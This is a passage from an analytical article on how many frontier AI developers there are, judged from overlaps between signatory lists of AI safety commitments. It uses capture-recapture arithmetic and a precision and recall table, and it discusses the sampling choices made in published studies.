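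The estimate assumes that both lists draw from the same population of companies. Regulation leads companies that do business in Europe to sign the EU Code, while the Seoul hosts sought signers worldwide. If each list includes some companies that would never appear on the other, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

The lists also date from different years. New companies alone cause little error, because the estimate then refers to the later date. If 20 of 40 developers sign the first text, ten more developers appear, and 25 of the 50 sign the second, the expected overlap is ten. This gives the correct estimate of 50. Companies that stop developing models inflate the estimate. If ten of the original 40 had also stopped, and 20 of the 40 developers then active had signed the second text, the expected overlap would be 7.5 and the estimate would be about 53 instead of 40.

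**The estimate assumes that the lists contain no ineligible names.** A company far from the frontier may sign because the promise requires little of it, or because it hopes to impress a customer or an official who controls access to chips. Such names usually make the estimate too high. Thirteen of the EU Code's 22 signers are on none of the other four lists, which is the main reason pairs that include the Code give such high estimates.

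A researcher could try removing the ineligible names first. The loose test leaves six names on the Seoul list, five on the Accord and four on each of the other three lists. But all the eligible names on the other lists are also on the Seoul list, so pairing Seoul with any of them gives an estimate of six developers. That implies the Seoul list omits nobody, although Epoch AI's data contain four more developers that pass the test and are on none of the five lists: Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines Lab. Overlap between lists can't reveal the companies a researcher most needs to find, which are those that no host has signed up.

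### Companies on several lists

Being on several lists might be better evidence of frontier status than being on one. The next table applies the loose test to the 43 organisations on the five lists. Recall is the share of the ten developers that pass.

| Commitments signed | Names | Pass the loose test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| At least four | 7 | 4 | 57% | 40% |
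| At least three | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| At least two | 12 | 5 | 42% | 50% |
| At least one | 43 | 6 | 14% | 60% |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only companies on every list, and all three pass. Someone who needs a few companies that are almost certainly frontier developers, for example to interview, could reasonably start with them. But counting only these three would miss seven of the ten.

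Ten companies have signed at least three of the commitments, which matches the number of frontier developers. But five of those signers (Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia) don't count as frontier developers, though Amazon and Microsoft might with newer data. A researcher who compared only the totals would miss this error.

The requirement that a company be on every list also becomes stricter whenever a new list appears. For example, adding the Paris Call as a sixth list would remove Google from the count.

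### Lists as a source of candidates

A signatory list is more useful at the start of a count, as a source of names to check. A researcher can cross off a wrong name after looking up the company's models, but won't check a company they haven't thought of. Missing names therefore do much more harm than wrong ones, so researchers should combine as many lists as possible.

The five lists together include six of the ten developers that pass the loose test. Adding the Chinese pledge raises the total to at least eight, because Zhang and colleagues name Alibaba and DeepSeek among its 17 signers. They name only four of the 17, so Moonshot may have signed too. The pledge also adds ByteDance and Baidu, two large developers that Epoch AI's index data don't cover.

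The researcher would then check every name against data on models and search the same data for strong models from companies on none of the lists. That search would find Thinking Machines Lab, and a recent index would add Xiaomi. The count would then come from the model data, but the lists would still help where those data are thin. Magic and Samsung have no model in Epoch AI's index data, so a researcher who used only those data might never consider them. Their names on the Seoul list are a reason to look for test results elsewhere.

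### Why a longer list doesn't mean more developers

Growth in the number of signers can also be mistaken for growth in the number of frontier developers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, eight companies made the access promise in November 2023, and 16 signed in Seoul six months later. The hosts had approached more companies, including some that already had models, and the number of frontier developers had not doubled. The magazine names the Technology Innovation Institute as new to the second list, but the institute had released Falcon 180B in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit.

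The four companies added in February 2025 weren't all new developers. Epoch AI's data includes a 01.AI model from November 2023 and an Nvidia model from February 2024. Both models predate the Seoul summit, so these two companies could have been on the original list.

The EU Code shows that the error can also go in the other direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists 27 signers as of December 2025, or 28 with xAI. Nine of the 28 are also on the Seoul list, so capture-recapture estimates that there are 62 developers. The European Commission listed only 22 signers in September 2026, including the same nine, which lowers the estimate to 49 even though no well-known developer had left.

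The Seoul list didn't change when Thinking Machines Lab first appeared in Epoch AI's data in July 2026. To find new entrants, a researcher should record when each developer first released a model that passed a fixed test, regardless of what it had signed.

### Signatory lists in published research

Researchers often need a sample of AI companies, and a signatory list is convenient because someone else has chosen the names. Whether using one causes a problem depends on what the researchers claim about the companies.

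Wang and colleagues scored all 16 White House signers, which they call "top AI companies". They mainly ask whether the signers kept their promises, and for that question the list has no missing or ineligible names, because the signers are the whole population. A reader would be wrong only to treat the signers' average score as the average for frontier developers, because just four of the 16 pass the loose test.

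The selection is more complicated in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. The study scored them on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scores were low, and the study found many promises too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

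Stelling and colleagues describe the 12 as AI companies that published frameworks, and they limit their conclusions to those frameworks. The sample includes only companies that published, so it can't show what the others would have written. If companies with weak plans are less likely to publish them, a full set of developers would have scored even lower than these 12 did.

The sample probably isn't limited to frontier developers either. METR counts 12 companies with published policies, including Naver, G42 and Magic. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three Chinese signers had published a framework, although the Future of Life Institute says Zhipu.ai has. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a sample of companies with published frameworks would include Naver but exclude Zhipu.ai, which has much stronger models.

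Researchers who define frontier developers by what it takes to build a model count far fewer of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which appeared five months after 16 companies signed in Seoul, says "only a handful" of companies are developing frontier AI. It argues that few can do so because the work needs so much computing power, energy, money and expertise. A handful is closer to the strict count of six than to the 16 Seoul signers, though the paper leaves open whether the number will stay so small.

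Naming the most important non-signers is a simple way to make a signatory list less misleading, because readers can then see which part of the industry the list leaves out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, says that many but not all developers have signed the EU Code, and identifies Meta and the Chinese companies as notable non-signers.

A better design is to choose the companies by other criteria and then record which of them have signed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored developers on how much they disclose, then compared signers of the EU Code with the rest. The signers, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average. According to the paper, the EU's rules probably don't explain much of the gap, because the Code came out midway through the study and nobody could yet be fined under the Act.

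*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of language models for public bodies, makes a similar comparison with 39 models from 13 providers. Signers of the Code had a mean transparency score of 27.6, against 26.3 for non-signers, a difference that the benchmark's authors call marginal. Four of the 13 providers (31%) had signed, but they had made 18 of the 39 models (46%), so the signers' share of the sample depends on whether the researcher counts companies or models.
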